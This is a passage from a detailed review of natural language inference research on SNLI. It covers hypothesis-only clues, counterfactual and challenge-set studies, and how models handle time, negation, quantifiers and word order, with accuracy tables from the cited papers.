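The clues in the hypothesis still suggest the old label, so a model that relies on them will get the edited pair wrong. One researcher wrote the edits and the other labelled the results without seeing the intended answers. They agreed well but not perfectly (0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). There were 300 edited SNLI pairs, 50 for each possible change of label. RoBERTa, which had no training on edited pairs, scored as follows:

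| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%, while a bag-of-words classifier with access to both sentences got only 16%. RoBERTa clearly did much more than react to the hypothesis. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong hypothesis-only baseline is a warning that models might be ignoring the premise, but not proof. They accept that clues can and do lead models to learn bad shortcuts, but object to dismissing everything a model has learned because its training data contained clues.

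This is good evidence against the claim that models ignore the premise, but weaker evidence against the claim that clues inflate their scores. RoBERTa scored 18 points lower on the edited pairs than on the ordinary test set. Some of that drop may be due to debatable labels or to unusual scenes like the ox in the Sahara, but these don't easily explain the worst result. RoBERTa got fewer than half the pairs right when the new premise made an originally neutral hypothesis true. Srikanth and Rudinger overlook this case when they describe accuracy on the edited pairs as consistently above 70%.

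A larger study the next year, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023), came to a more mixed conclusion. The researchers replaced each premise with one chosen at random from the same dataset, so a hypothesis about shuffling men might be paired with "The dog barked". The two sentences are then unrelated, so the right label is almost always neutral. The researchers counted how often a model changed its answer on pairs it had originally labelled entailment or contradiction.

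When the premise was replaced with an unrelated one, twelve models trained on MultiNLI changed their answers between 47% and 82% of the time. The rest of the time, they still labeled the hypothesis as proved or refuted by the unrelated premise. Models trained on the 2005 RTE data changed their answers at least 97% of the time. The problem was easy to fix in one MultiNLI model. When Elazar and colleagues added pairs with random premises to its training data, its rate rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and its accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at 89.3%.

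They left SNLI out because its captions are so alike. In a sample of 50 random pairings, neutral was the right label for only 70%, since both sentences often mentioned "a man" and SNLI's convention treats them as the same man. Elazar and colleagues found that the strength of the clues in a dataset was a poor guide to how its models behaved. In some reading-comprehension datasets, for example, the question alone revealed a lot about the answer, yet the models still responded to changes in the passage. So SNLI-trained models don't necessarily do even worse than MultiNLI-trained ones, although labels are easier to guess from SNLI's hypotheses.

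The two studies report similar numbers but draw different conclusions. When Srikanth and Rudinger's edits made an entailment or a contradiction neutral, RoBERTa followed the change 76% to 78% of the time. The two RoBERTa models that Elazar and colleagues trained on MultiNLI changed their answers 70% and 73% of the time. Srikanth and Rudinger treat such a rate as evidence that models use the premise, while Elazar and colleagues treat it as evidence that they often don't. Both are right, because these models usually take the premise into account but follow the hypothesis instead in about a quarter of these cases.

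### Clues that need both sentences

A hypothesis-only baseline can miss clues. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows this with two deliberately broken versions of SNLI. In the simpler one, each hypothesis appears three times, once with each label, and the premise is replaced by the name of that label. A hypothesis-only classifier can do no better than chance, because the same sentence has three different labels. The dataset therefore appears free of clues by that test, but a model given both sentences can read every label from the premise.

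A premise-only classifier would expose that trick, so for the other version they hid the label in a pair of code words, one in each sentence. For example, code word A in the premise means entailment if the hypothesis contains B, contradiction if it contains F and neutral if it contains D. Each code word also appears in other pairs with other labels, so neither sentence's code word reveals the label by itself, but seeing both makes the task trivial.

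Feng and colleagues then looked for such clues in the real SNLI. A BERT model given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised its score to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the pairs it had previously got wrong. One of these pairs has the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and a premise that ends in "camera". A person couldn't infer from the word "camera" whether a boy is crying. But people in SNLI tend to smile at cameras, and the training set contains similar pairs in which a smiling child makes "crying" a contradiction.

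Feng and colleagues attribute the whole gain to such artifacts. That seems too strict, since a noun from the premise can also be real evidence. In another of their examples, the premise is about a toy train, the noun is "train", and the hypothesis says that a boy is playing with toys. A person who saw only that noun and the hypothesis might well guess correctly too. Still, the experiment shows that a good score on the Hard subset doesn't prove that a model has understood the premise. Gururangan and colleagues selected those pairs with a classifier that used only the hypotheses, so clues that involve both sentences could remain in the subset.

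The most obvious such clue is word overlap. In SNLI, when two sentences share nearly all their words, the first usually entails the second. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, created 8,193 pairs for which this rule mostly gives the wrong answer. They took premises from SNLI's training set and replaced one word or short phrase in each to make a hypothesis. "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar", which is a contradiction under SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same event. Replacing a word with a synonym, such as "sad" with "unhappy", gave an entailment. All the new words occur in SNLI's training set, and three crowd workers checked each pair.

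The pairs were easier than SNLI's for people, with an estimated human accuracy of 94.1% compared with 87.7%. The models trained on SNLI had much more trouble:

| System | SNLI test set | Single-word replacements |
|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| KIM (ESIM with WordNet) | 88.6% | 83.5% |
| WordNet lookup alone | – | 85.8% |

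The last system in the table only looks up the two differing words in WordNet, a hand-built database of how words relate to each other, and it beat all the neural networks. Access to WordNet also gave KIM most of its advantage over ESIM, although the two were less than a point apart on SNLI itself. Evidently, SNLI's test set requires little of this knowledge, or at least its scores don't show which systems lack it.

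Because 87% of the new pairs are contradictions, a program that always answered "contradiction" would have beaten every system in the table. For this reason, Glockner and colleagues advise against using the set as a main benchmark. But the imbalance also makes the systems' failure more informative. ESIM got 99.7% of the synonyms right but only 25% of the pairs with two different countries, which is consistent with it treating nearly identical sentences as entailments unless it had learned otherwise.

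ESIM's accuracy depended heavily on the training set. It labelled 96% of the colour pairs correctly, but only 21% of the ordinal numbers ("fifth" and "16th") and 3% of the planets. Glockner and colleagues counted how often the two words of each replacement had appeared together in a training contradiction, one in the premise and the other in the hypothesis. ESIM's accuracy was 40% for pairs with no such examples, 71% for pairs with one to four, and 98.5% for pairs with a hundred or more.

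Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018) examined these memorised word pairs more closely in *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*. They took training pairs with related words in the two sentences, such as a soccer game "at sunset" and a basketball game "at sunrise", and swapped the words. Swapping opposites keeps the label the same, because they are opposites in either order. Swapping a general and a specific term may change it, since siblings on a footbridge are on a bridge, but siblings on a bridge needn't be on a footbridge. The researchers also replaced one of two opposites with a word close in meaning to the other. For example, "an elderly woman" and "a young mother" became "an elderly woman" and "an aged mother", which changed the label from contradiction to neutral.

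| Pairs | DAM | ESIM |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites, original order | 94.6% | 97.0% |
| Opposites, swapped | 94.6% | 93.3% |
| One opposite replaced, label changes | 63–65% | 55–57% |
| General and specific terms, original order | 81.9% | 89.8% |
| General and specific terms, swapped, label changes | 50.9% | 31.5% |

The models did well on the pairs with swapped opposites, but this doesn't show that they learned how opposites work. The swap left the label unchanged, so they could get these pairs right without taking it into account. When a change did affect the label, accuracy fell sharply, and ESIM's dropped to 31.5%, slightly below random guessing. In one group of altered pairs whose label had changed, ESIM gave the old label in 100 of its 131 errors.

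DAM's results for individual word pairs also suggest memorisation. DAM correctly labelled 98.5% of sentence pairs when the swapped opposites had mostly occurred in contradictions during training, but 81% when they had mostly occurred in neutral pairs. Its accuracy was 50% when it had seen the two words only in the reverse order, such as "sunset" in the premise and "sunrise" in the hypothesis before being tested on the opposite arrangement. There were only 40 such cases, and the models had no similar trouble with unseen pairs of general and specific terms. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues think the models could infer these relations from their word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent each word's typical contexts.

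The design probably exaggerates the failures somewhat. All the original pairs came from the training set, so the models had already learned their labels. A model that repeats the old label may be recalling that example, and might be more likely to change its answer for a scene it has never seen. The use of training pairs also makes the high scores on the unaltered pairs less impressive.

All the models in these two 2018 tests predate BERT and its successors, which train on large amounts of ordinary text before training on any NLI pairs. This earlier training seems to have fixed the problem with single-word replacements. The best model that Gupta and colleagues tested scored 97.9% on Glockner and colleagues' pairs, far above the 87% that always answering "contradiction" would score, and models of various types and sizes did well. The same study found less progress on SNLI pairs that people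 had edited to change the label, a method similar to Srikanth and Rudinger's. The best score was 82.9%, about nine points below the same model's ordinary result.

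## Does SNLI test reasoning about time, belief or possibility?

SNLI pairs rarely require reasoning about time, belief or possibility. Even if a model labelled every pair correctly without using any clues, that would be little evidence that it can do this kind of reasoning.

Many everyday inferences depend on reasoning about time, belief or possibility. If Jane has arrived in London, she is there now, but if she will arrive later, she isn't there yet. If she knows that a shop is shut, it is shut, but if she only believes it is, it may be open. If it might rain, it might also stay dry.

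*Probing Language Models for Understanding of Temporal Expressions* (Thukral, Kukreja and Kavouras, 2021) gives the premise "They got married in March" and the hypothesis "They got married before July", with the label entailment. To get this right by reasoning, a system has to know the order of the months and assume that both sentences are about the same year. For the SNLI pair about a soccer game, it only has to know that soccer is a sport and treat the "males" as men.

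### What people leave out of captions

A photo shows a single moment, which people usually describe in the present tense. It doesn't show what anyone in it believes, or what will happen next. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photo of a boy throwing a ball. Few people would add that the ball will fall, because that is too obvious to mention, and they can't be sure of any less obvious prediction.

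Kamath and colleagues tested this with 100 photos from COCO, another collection of captioned images. COCO's original instructions told writers not to describe what might have happened earlier or later. Under these instructions, only 2 of 100 new captions expressed a relation in time. When the researchers asked for such relations, 44 of 100 did. So people can write about time when captioning a photo, but they seldom do unless asked. SNLI's premises come from a different collection, so the exact figures may not apply to SNLI.

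The workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses could have mentioned other times, but they mostly didn't, because their task was to write captions for the same photo. The main exceptions are neutral hypotheses that mention a purpose, such as the one about puppies running "to catch a stick". A system can label this hypothesis correctly just by checking whether the premise mentions a stick, without working out whether the puppies will catch it.

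SNLI's verbs also suggest that little happens over time. *SWAG* (2018) introduced a dataset based on videos, in which a system chooses what happens next from four options. Compared with that dataset, SNLI has more static verbs, such as "sit" and "wear", and fewer that mark a change, such as "start" and "come". ESIM scores above 85% on SNLI, but a version that had to choose among SWAG's endings using SNLI's notion of entailment was right only 36.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

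### The original claim

Williams and colleagues wrote that temporal reasoning, belief and modality are "rare enough to be irrelevant to task performance" in SNLI, meaning that a model could fail on all such pairs and its score would barely drop. Negru and colleagues later made the stronger claim that SNLI leaves temporal reasoning out.

Williams and colleagues also counted how many pairs in each corpus's development set contain certain kinds of words:

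| Feature | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Modal verbs ("should") | under 1% | 28% |
| Belief verbs ("know", "think") | under 1% | 19% |
| Time terms ("then", "today", months, weekdays) | 19% | 36% |
| Discourse markers ("however", "despite") | under 1% | 14% |
| Conditionals ("if") | 4% | 15% |
| Quantifiers ("many", "all") | 33% | 63% |
| Negation | 5% | 31% |

The counts support the claim for belief and modality. A model that got every pair with a modal verb wrong, or every pair with a belief verb wrong, would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

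The same argument doesn't work for time, because a model that failed on every pair with a time term would lose 19 points. SNLI does include time terms, about half as many as MultiNLI. If temporal reasoning is still irrelevant to SNLI scores, it must be because most of these pairs don't require it.

### Why time words are a poor measure

A pair can contain a time word without requiring reasoning about time. If a premise says that children are playing outside today and the hypothesis says that they are asleep, "today" doesn't affect the label. Reasoning about time can also be necessary when a pair contains no time word. "George has acquired the house" entails that he owns it, but "George is acquiring the house" doesn't.

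The best evidence of how much this matters comes from MultiNLI. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017), a report on a competition that used the corpus, analyzes 1,000 of its pairs. Only 3% of the pairs in one half of the sample and 8% in the other needed reasoning about time or quantity, although 36% of MultiNLI pairs contain a time term. So at most about one in six of the pairs with a time term needed temporal reasoning, unless the sample was unusual. At the same rate, about 3% of SNLI pairs would need temporal reasoning, although 19% contain a time term. This is a rough guess, because photo captions may use time words differently from telephone calls or government reports.

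Keyword searches also find words unrelated to the intended topic. In the training data for one image-captioning model, Kamath and colleagues found temporal keywords in 2.9% of the texts, but estimated from a manual check that only 0.3% expressed a relation in time. Some of the SNLI counts look suspicious too. The 4% of pairs reported to contain "if" is surprising when fewer than 1% contain a modal verb. The search may also have found these letters inside words like "lifting". If so, it could also have found "now" in "snow", which would inflate the count of time terms.

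Automatic counts of tense are no more reliable. Williams and colleagues found that the tenses of the two sentences match in 62% of SNLI's development pairs, while Vu and colleagues found that they differ in 76% of its test pairs. The development and test sets are too similar for both figures to measure the same thing. Vu and colleagues' program may have counted "runs" and "is running" as different tenses, though both describe the present.

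Vu and colleagues sorted a sample of test pairs by hand and found that 20% depended on different people or things and 19% on incompatible actions. They had no category for time, belief or possibility, which suggests that such pairs didn't stand out, but the researchers may also not have looked for them.

A more direct test is to remove the information about time and see how much the score drops. In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026) did something close to this by converting each sentence into three-part statements, such as "child AtLocation outdoors", and training a small language model on these statements alone. The format can't distinguish "since 1953" from "in 1953", or what is true from what someone believes or what may be true.

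On SNLI, the model scored 89.7%, 1.9 points below the same model trained on the original sentences. On Adversarial NLI, a dataset whose writers were trying to fool strong models, the loss was between 9 and 14 points. The format also drops comparisons and other details that matter in longer texts, so the loss of information about time, belief and possibility accounts for only part of the larger drop, and probably only part of the 1.9 points on SNLI.

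The share of SNLI pairs that require such reasoning could still be higher than 1.9%, because a model that lacks the relevant information can often guess the label from other clues. But the effect on the score is small, as Williams and colleagues originally claimed.

### Do models trained on these corpora understand time?

Models may have an ability that SNLI doesn't measure, since they could have learned it from other text. Their SNLI scores would be about the same with or without it, so researchers have to test for it with other sentence pairs.

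Kober, Bijl de Vroe and Steedman (2019), in *Temporal and Aspectual Entailment*, tested an LSTM trained on SNLI. They wrote 11,138 pairs of short sentences that differ in the tense or form of the verb. For example, "John is visiting London" entails that he has arrived there, but "John will visit London" doesn't. The LSTM scored 83% on SNLI's development set, but on the new pairs neither it nor any of the six other models did better than always answering "not entailed", which is right 78% of the time. The labels are debatable, since the two annotators initially disagreed on almost 20% of the pairs and settled these by discussion.

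The better-known tests used models trained on MultiNLI. Vashishtha, Poliak and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Reasoning in Natural Language Inference*, turned four existing collections of text with information about events into five NLI datasets, with more than a million pairs in total. Four of the datasets are about the order of events. For example, "We waited until 2:25 PM and then left" entails that the waiting started before the leaving started. The fifth is about duration, such as whether a wait took less than an hour. There are only two labels, entailed and not entailed. These are the results for RoBERTa, the strongest model they tried:

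| Dataset | Majority class | Trained on MultiNLI | Trained on the dataset | Trained on its hypotheses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDS-Time, duration | 50.0% | 50.3% | 94.5% | 91.5% |
| UDS-Time, order | 54.5% | 55.0% | 80.2% | 71.2% |
| TempEval3, order | 54.6% | 54.9% | 54.6% | 63.3% |
| TimeBank-Dense, order | 50.5% | 51.0% | 94.6% | 68.8% |
| RED, order | 52.5% | 53.0% | 80.6% | 52.5% |

The model trained on MultiNLI never scored more than half a point above what it would get by always choosing the most common label, so it may have given the same answer to almost every pair. Part of the problem could be the wording, since people rarely write sentences like "The waiting started before the leaving started". A simpler model trained on MultiNLI scored about 34% on the order datasets, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. Poor reasoning about time wouldn't be enough to explain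 a score that low.

Training on the new datasets helped a lot on four of the five, but the duration dataset has the same weakness as SNLI. RoBERTa scored 91.5% on it without the premise, probably because most events have a typical length. For example, a system can guess that a wait took less than a day without reading the premise.

Thukral and colleagues avoided some of these problems by generating simple sentences from templates. They tested RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a similar but slightly stronger model. Both had been trained on MultiNLI and scored above 90% on it.

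| Ability | Majority class | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | RoBERTa after training on the templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of dates and times | 40.3% | 52.8% | 51.6% | 99.8% |
| Length of a period | 50.0% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 91.9% |
| Conversion between units | 33.3% | 35.5% | 45.0% | 99.97% |

The models had some ability to judge order. They were right about 75% of the time when the premise gave a fixed time, as in "He left his job at 12 PM", but only 28% of the time when it gave an open-ended period, such as "after 12 PM". Some of these labels are questionable, however. "He left his job after 12 PM" contradicts "He left his job before 9 AM" only if we assume that both sentences refer to the same day.

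DeBERTa labeled 83% of the pairs about how long events last as "entailment". It often gave that label to the claim that a meeting from 12 PM to 5 PM had lasted six hours, but made this mistake less often when the claim was fifty hours.

The near-perfect scores after training show that these models could learn the patterns, but not necessarily that they learned to reason about time in general, because the training and test sentences described different events but came from the same set of rules. *LoNLI* (Tarunesh, Aditya and Choudhury, 2021), which also used templates, tested 17 abilities and found that temporal reasoning was one of the hardest for NLI systems and difficult to learn from training on the other abilities.

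Vashishtha and colleagues, like Thukral and colleagues, found that a high MultiNLI score doesn't guarantee that a model understands time, even though MultiNLI has almost twice as many time terms as SNLI. Neither group trained a model on SNLI. It would be surprising if models learned more about time from it, but of these studies only the one by Kober and colleagues tested this directly.

### Recent language models

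The models in those studies date from 2021 or earlier, so their failures are weak evidence about current systems. More recent studies still find weaknesses, though not always the same ones.

Ma and Miyao (2026), in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models*, tested seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs in the same format as SNLI, and instructed the models to follow strict logic. If a boy was running, it follows that he ran, but if a carpenter was building a gazebo, it doesn't follow that he built it. The models got nearly all the pairs like the running example right, but in pairs like the gazebo example they wrongly concluded that the work was finished in 53% to 100% of cases. Even when the premise added, for example, that a storm had destroyed the frame, they said the work was completed in 46% to 75% of cases.

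Explaining the rule helped some models. Qwen2.5's error rate on unfinished actions fell from 53% to 9%, but its accuracy on pairs like the running example also fell, from 97% to 72%. All seven models are much smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so these results can't show how those systems would do.

*Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a much harder task. The models had to read a story and state how each event relates in time to every other, choosing from 13 relations such as "before", "during" and "overlaps". In stories with 8 to 15 events, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was right on 82% of the event pairs it answered and GPT-6-Luna on 80%. Across all the stories, always answering "before" would be right on about 61% of pairs.

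Both models did worse on longer stories, but much of their low overall score came from formatting mistakes. They had to write the answers as a large grid, and one extra or missing symbol made a whole row unusable. They failed more clearly at reasoning about flashbacks and partly overlapping events, which they almost never identified correctly. Neither model was the strongest its maker offered.

A score on a temporal benchmark may reflect more than temporal reasoning. In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on temporal questions. The models' scores rose by 7 to 23 points on new questions from the same dataset, but changed by only −3 to +1 points on another dataset meant to test the same kind of reasoning. The researchers also rated what each question demands, and found that performance depended more on background knowledge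 than on logical or numerical reasoning. A model can therefore do well on one of these tests because it knows how long things usually take or what order they happen in, and still fail when a text describes something unusual.

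## Does SNLI test how words combine into meaning?

SNLI tests how words combine into meaning only to a small extent. A model that ignores word order can label about 80% of the test pairs correctly. In two experiments, researchers taught a model to handle comparisons or negations that it had been getting wrong, and its SNLI score hardly changed.

The ability in question is compositional reasoning, which means working out what a sentence means from its words and how they fit together. Here are three examples:

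- Word order: "A dog bites a man" and "A man bites a dog" contain the same words but describe different events.
- Negation: if a girl is dancing, she is moving. But if she is not dancing, she may still be moving.
- Quantifiers: "Some dogs are barking" entails "Some animals are barking". But "No dogs are barking" doesn't entail "No animals are barking", because a seal might be.

Replacing a noun after "some" with a more general one keeps a true sentence true, so "Some dogs are barking" entails "Some animals are barking". After "no", the replacement has to be more specific, so "No animals are barking" entails "No dogs are barking". Linguists call the position after "some" upward monotone and the position after "no" downward monotone.

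One sentence can contain both kinds. *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "Every person bought a movie ticket", which entails "Every young person bought a ticket". Here "person" becomes more specific and "movie ticket" becomes more general. To get this right, a system has to know how "every" affects each part of the sentence, as well as how the words are related.

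### Scores without word order

A model that represents each word as a vector and adds up the vectors in each sentence ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same representation. A model of this kind that Bowman and colleagues trained in 2015 scored 75.3% on SNLI. Their LSTM, which reads the words in order, scored 77.6%, and a simpler network that also reads them in order scored only 72.2%.

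Two years later, Williams and colleagues trained stronger models on SNLI and, separately, on MultiNLI:

| Model | Uses word order | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed word vectors | no | 80.6% | 64.8% |
| LSTM reading in both directions | yes | 81.5% | 66.9% |
| ESIM | yes | 86.7% | 72.3% |

The six-point gap between the word-sum model and ESIM probably overstates the value of word order. ESIM also compares individual words across the two sentences, while the word-sum model and the LSTM first compress each sentence into a single vector. The LSTM is therefore a fairer comparison, and on SNLI it scored less than a point higher than the word-sum model. That could mean SNLI rarely requires word order or that the LSTM used it poorly. The LSTM's gain on MultiNLI was only slightly larger.

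Features based on two-word sequences are more useful. When Bowman and colleagues removed them from their best classifier, its accuracy fell from 78.2% to 71.6%. They suggest these sequences help it recognise explicit negations and the adjectives that go with a noun.

Few SNLI pairs isolate the effect of word order. Williams and colleagues found that only 1.6% of hypotheses differ from their premises by a single added, replaced or moved word.

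### The errors that SNLI's creators found

Some SNLI pairs depend on who does what to whom, and Bowman and colleagues reported in 2015 that all their models failed on them. In one pair, the premise describes a woman preparing ingredients for a bowl of soup, and the hypothesis is "A soup bowl prepares a woman". In another, the premise describes a German shepherd biting a man wearing padded arm protection, and the models wrongly labeled "A man bit a dog" as following from it.

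Bowman and colleagues trace these errors to the way people write captions. A caption's subject is usually the main thing in the photo, and the workers mostly kept the same subject in their hypotheses. A model can therefore do well by assuming that a woman mentioned in both sentences plays the same role in each. Bowman and colleagues expected models with explicit information about grammar to do better on the exceptions.

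Other errors involved the meaning of phrases. The models labeled a man placing an order in a deli as contradicting a man buying a sandwich there. They also predicted that "A young girl throws sand toward the ocean" entails that she "can't stand the ocean", presumably because they associated "throws" with "can't stand".

### Comparisons with the same words

Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, built a test that no model can pass without using word order. They generated about 44,000 pairs from comparisons such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man". Each premise has one entailed and one contradicted hypothesis, which contain the same words in a different order. A model that ignores word order must give both hypotheses the same label, so it can't score above 50%.

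They tested InferSent, the network that Poliak and colleagues later adapted for their hypothesis-only baseline. It scored 84.8% on SNLI. These are its results on the comparisons, next to those of a model that averages word vectors:

| Entailed hypothesis | Contradicted hypothesis | Word average | InferSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman is more cheerful than the man | The man is more cheerful than the woman | 50.0% | 50.4% |
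| The man is less cheerful than the woman | The woman is less cheerful than the man | 30.2% | 50.4% |
| The man is not more cheerful than the woman | The woman is not more cheerful than the man | 49.0% | 45.2% |

InferSent did no better than a model that ignores word order could have done. It labelled almost all the pairs in the first row as entailments and almost all those in the second as contradictions. It also tended to label pairs in the third row as contradictions.

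Dasgupta and colleagues found patterns in SNLI that would encourage these answers. Among the 1,000 pairs whose sentences share the most words, only 8.5% are contradictions. Across the whole corpus, contradictions make up 61% of the pairs that contain opposites and 58% of those that contain a negation.

The explanation is less convincing for "more" and "less". The comparison pairs share nearly all their words, and among the 10,000 SNLI pairs with the most overlap, opposites are only a weak sign of contradiction. Of the pairs that contain opposites, 29% are contradictions, compared with 25% overall. Negation remains a strong sign, since 60% of the pairs that contain it are contradictions, but the published percentages imply that there are only about 50 such pairs.

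The researchers then trained a new copy of InferSent on SNLI mixed with 40,000 comparisons. It got nearly all the new comparisons right and scored 85.0% on SNLI, compared with 84.8% for the original. This is some of the best evidence that SNLI doesn't measure the ability to combine words into meaning, because two models with very different accuracy on comparisons have nearly the same SNLI score.

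### Negation and quantifiers

A third of SNLI's development pairs contain a quantifier, but photo captions don't cover many of the inferences that quantifiers allow. Much reasoning with quantifiers is about things in general, while SNLI's sentences describe particular scenes. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2019), in *What Kind of Natural Language Inference are NLP Systems Learning*, ask what picture could have the caption "all men are human".

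SNLI also has very few pairs that test how negation changes an inference. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) found only 38 pairs with a negation in both sentences, so they made 2,678 new ones by replacing one noun in SNLI sentences with a more general or more specific one. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails that they are not holding flowers, but without "not", holding flowers entails holding plants.

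All the nouns the researchers inserted occur in SNLI's training data, and the labels are evenly split between entailment and neutral. After scoring models trained only on SNLI, they trained them further on some of the pairs with "not". They then tested the models on other pairs with "not", whose nouns hadn't appeared in this extra training.

| Model | SNLI | Without "not" | With "not" | SNLI after extra training | With "not" after extra training |
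|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed word vectors | 78.9% | 64.6% | 22.9% | 65.9% | 95.5% |
| LSTM | 81.6% | 73.2% | 37.9% | 74.6% | 93.5% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 86.6% | 39.4% | 56.9% | 96.2% |
| BERT | 90.8% | 94.4% | 2.2% | 90.5% | 90.0% |

BERT had clearly learned that flowers are plants, since it got 94.4% of the pairs without "not" right. But it scored 2.2% on the pairs with "not", so it almost always gave the answer that would have been correct without the negation. A model can do this and still score above 90% on SNLI. After the extra training, BERT got most of the negated pairs right, and its SNLI score fell by only 0.3 points.

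Yanaka and colleagues tested a wider range of words, including "every", "few" and "without". Their set has 5,382 pairs, partly from crowd workers and partly from linguistics publications. A model has to decide only whether the hypothesis follows. These are the scores for upward pairs, where a more general phrase follows from a more specific one, and downward pairs, where the reverse holds:

| Model | Training data | Upward | Downward |
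|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | – | 65.5% | 63.3% |
| BiMPM | SNLI | 53.5% | 57.6% |
| BERT | SNLI | 50.1% | 46.8% |
| DAM | SNLI | 66.1% | 42.1% |
| ESIM | SNLI | 71.1% | 45.2% |
| KIM | SNLI | 78.8% | 30.3% |
| BERT | MultiNLI | 82.7% | 22.8% |

On the downward pairs, every model did worse than a program that always gave the more common answer. All except BiMPM also did worse on these than on the upward pairs. The models that did best on upward pairs tended to do worst on downward ones, which would be expected if they accepted replacing a word with a more general one in any sentence.

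The word "few" caused particular trouble, appearing in 148 of the 394 pairs that every model got wrong. When the researchers replaced "few" with "a few" or removed it, BERT's answers stayed the same, although "few of the books" and "a few of the books" allow opposite inferences.

People don't find these inferences easy either. When crowd workers judged 15,339 candidate pairs, all three workers agreed with the logically correct label on only 22%. Some of the remaining pairs contained unnatural sentences, but strict logic can also differ from how people reason in normal conversation. "I saw a dog" entails "I saw a dog or a small cat with green eyes", yet hardly anyone would draw that conclusion. The crowd-written pairs in the final set all come from the 22% on which the workers agreed with the correct label, so doubtful labels are unlikely to explain the models' failures on them.

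### Apples and oranges

The models also had trouble with very simple sentences. *Simple but Challenging* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa after training each on either SNLI or MultiNLI. Its test, Simple Pair, uses sentences like "The apple is expensive" and "The professor saw the dog", and the intended label is always neutral. Every model scored below 28.3% on pairs of single simple sentences, and below 35.4% when the premise joined two of them with "and". Random guessing would get about a third right.

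One of two problems that Luo and colleagues diagnose is an event coreference bias, in which models assume that both sentences describe the same event. The models treated "The apple is expensive" as contradicting "The banana is expensive", as if both were about a single piece of fruit. To check this, the researchers made hypotheses that repeated the premise and added something unrelated, such as "The apple is expensive and the orange is juicy". The models recognised these as neutral much more often than hypotheses with two unrelated statements.

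Under SNLI's same-scene convention, "contradiction" is a defensible answer for the apple and the banana. A model that gives this answer isn't really failing to combine words, and may be doing what it learned from its training data.

A less excusable problem is that BERT and RoBERTa tended to attach descriptions to the wrong nouns, which Luo and colleagues call a failure of compositional binding. From "The apple is expensive and the orange is sweet", the two models tended to conclude that the apple is sweet. When the orange was "not sweet", they tended to conclude that the apple was not sweet, so they correctly joined "not" to "sweet" but attached the result to the wrong fruit. The DeBERTa models mostly made a different mistake and labelled such sentence pairs as contradictions.

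Five people labelled a sample of 200 pairs and usually chose neutral. Luo and colleagues accept that a few of the intended labels are wrong, but not enough to explain scores this low.

The researchers then added 6,000 similar examples, about 1% of the size of SNLI, to the training data. All three labels were equally common in these examples. The models now scored close to 100% on Simple Pair and did about as well as before on SNLI and MultiNLI.

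The researchers tested whether the models had just memorised the templates by applying the same method to real sentences from the two corpora. They joined two unrelated premises and swapped the subjects to make the hypothesis. Before the extra training, every model got more than 85% of these pairs wrong. Afterwards, accuracy rose by up to 48 percentage points for models trained on SNLI and 57 for those trained on MultiNLI. These figures imply that every model still got more than a quarter of the pairs wrong.

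### Is the fault in the data or the model?

These repairs support the common defence that the models could have learned to combine words, but SNLI contained too few suitable examples. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, test this idea by training a model on a small part of a challenge set, then scoring it on both the original test and the rest of the challenge set. If both scores are high, the original data probably lacked variety. If the challenge score stays low, the weakness is probably in the model itself. If the original score drops, the two sets conflict, for example because they contain different clues.

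They applied it to ESIM and DAM, both trained on MultiNLI, and found all three outcomes. One challenge set added the phrase "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, which made the models predict "contradiction" too often. Training ESIM on only 100 of these examples recovered over 90% of the lost accuracy. Training on examples with spelling errors did little to improve accuracy on misspelled sentences. Both models improved easily on a third set, which tested numerical reasoning, but then did substantially worse on MultiNLI.

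A model may not have learned the intended skill even if its errors are quickly fixed. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules were enough to score over 80% on the numerical set. For instance, 35% of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral.

The negation experiment by Geiger and colleagues has a similar weakness. After the extra training, even the model that sums word vectors scored 95.5% on the negated pairs. Every pair in that test contained "not", so a model could pass by reversing its usual answers. Geiger and colleagues consider the test scores weak evidence, so they also altered BERT's internal state and observed how its answers changed. On large subsets of the pairs, BERT behaved as if it first computed the relation between the two nouns and then reversed it when "not" was present, which is better evidence that it had learned a rule.

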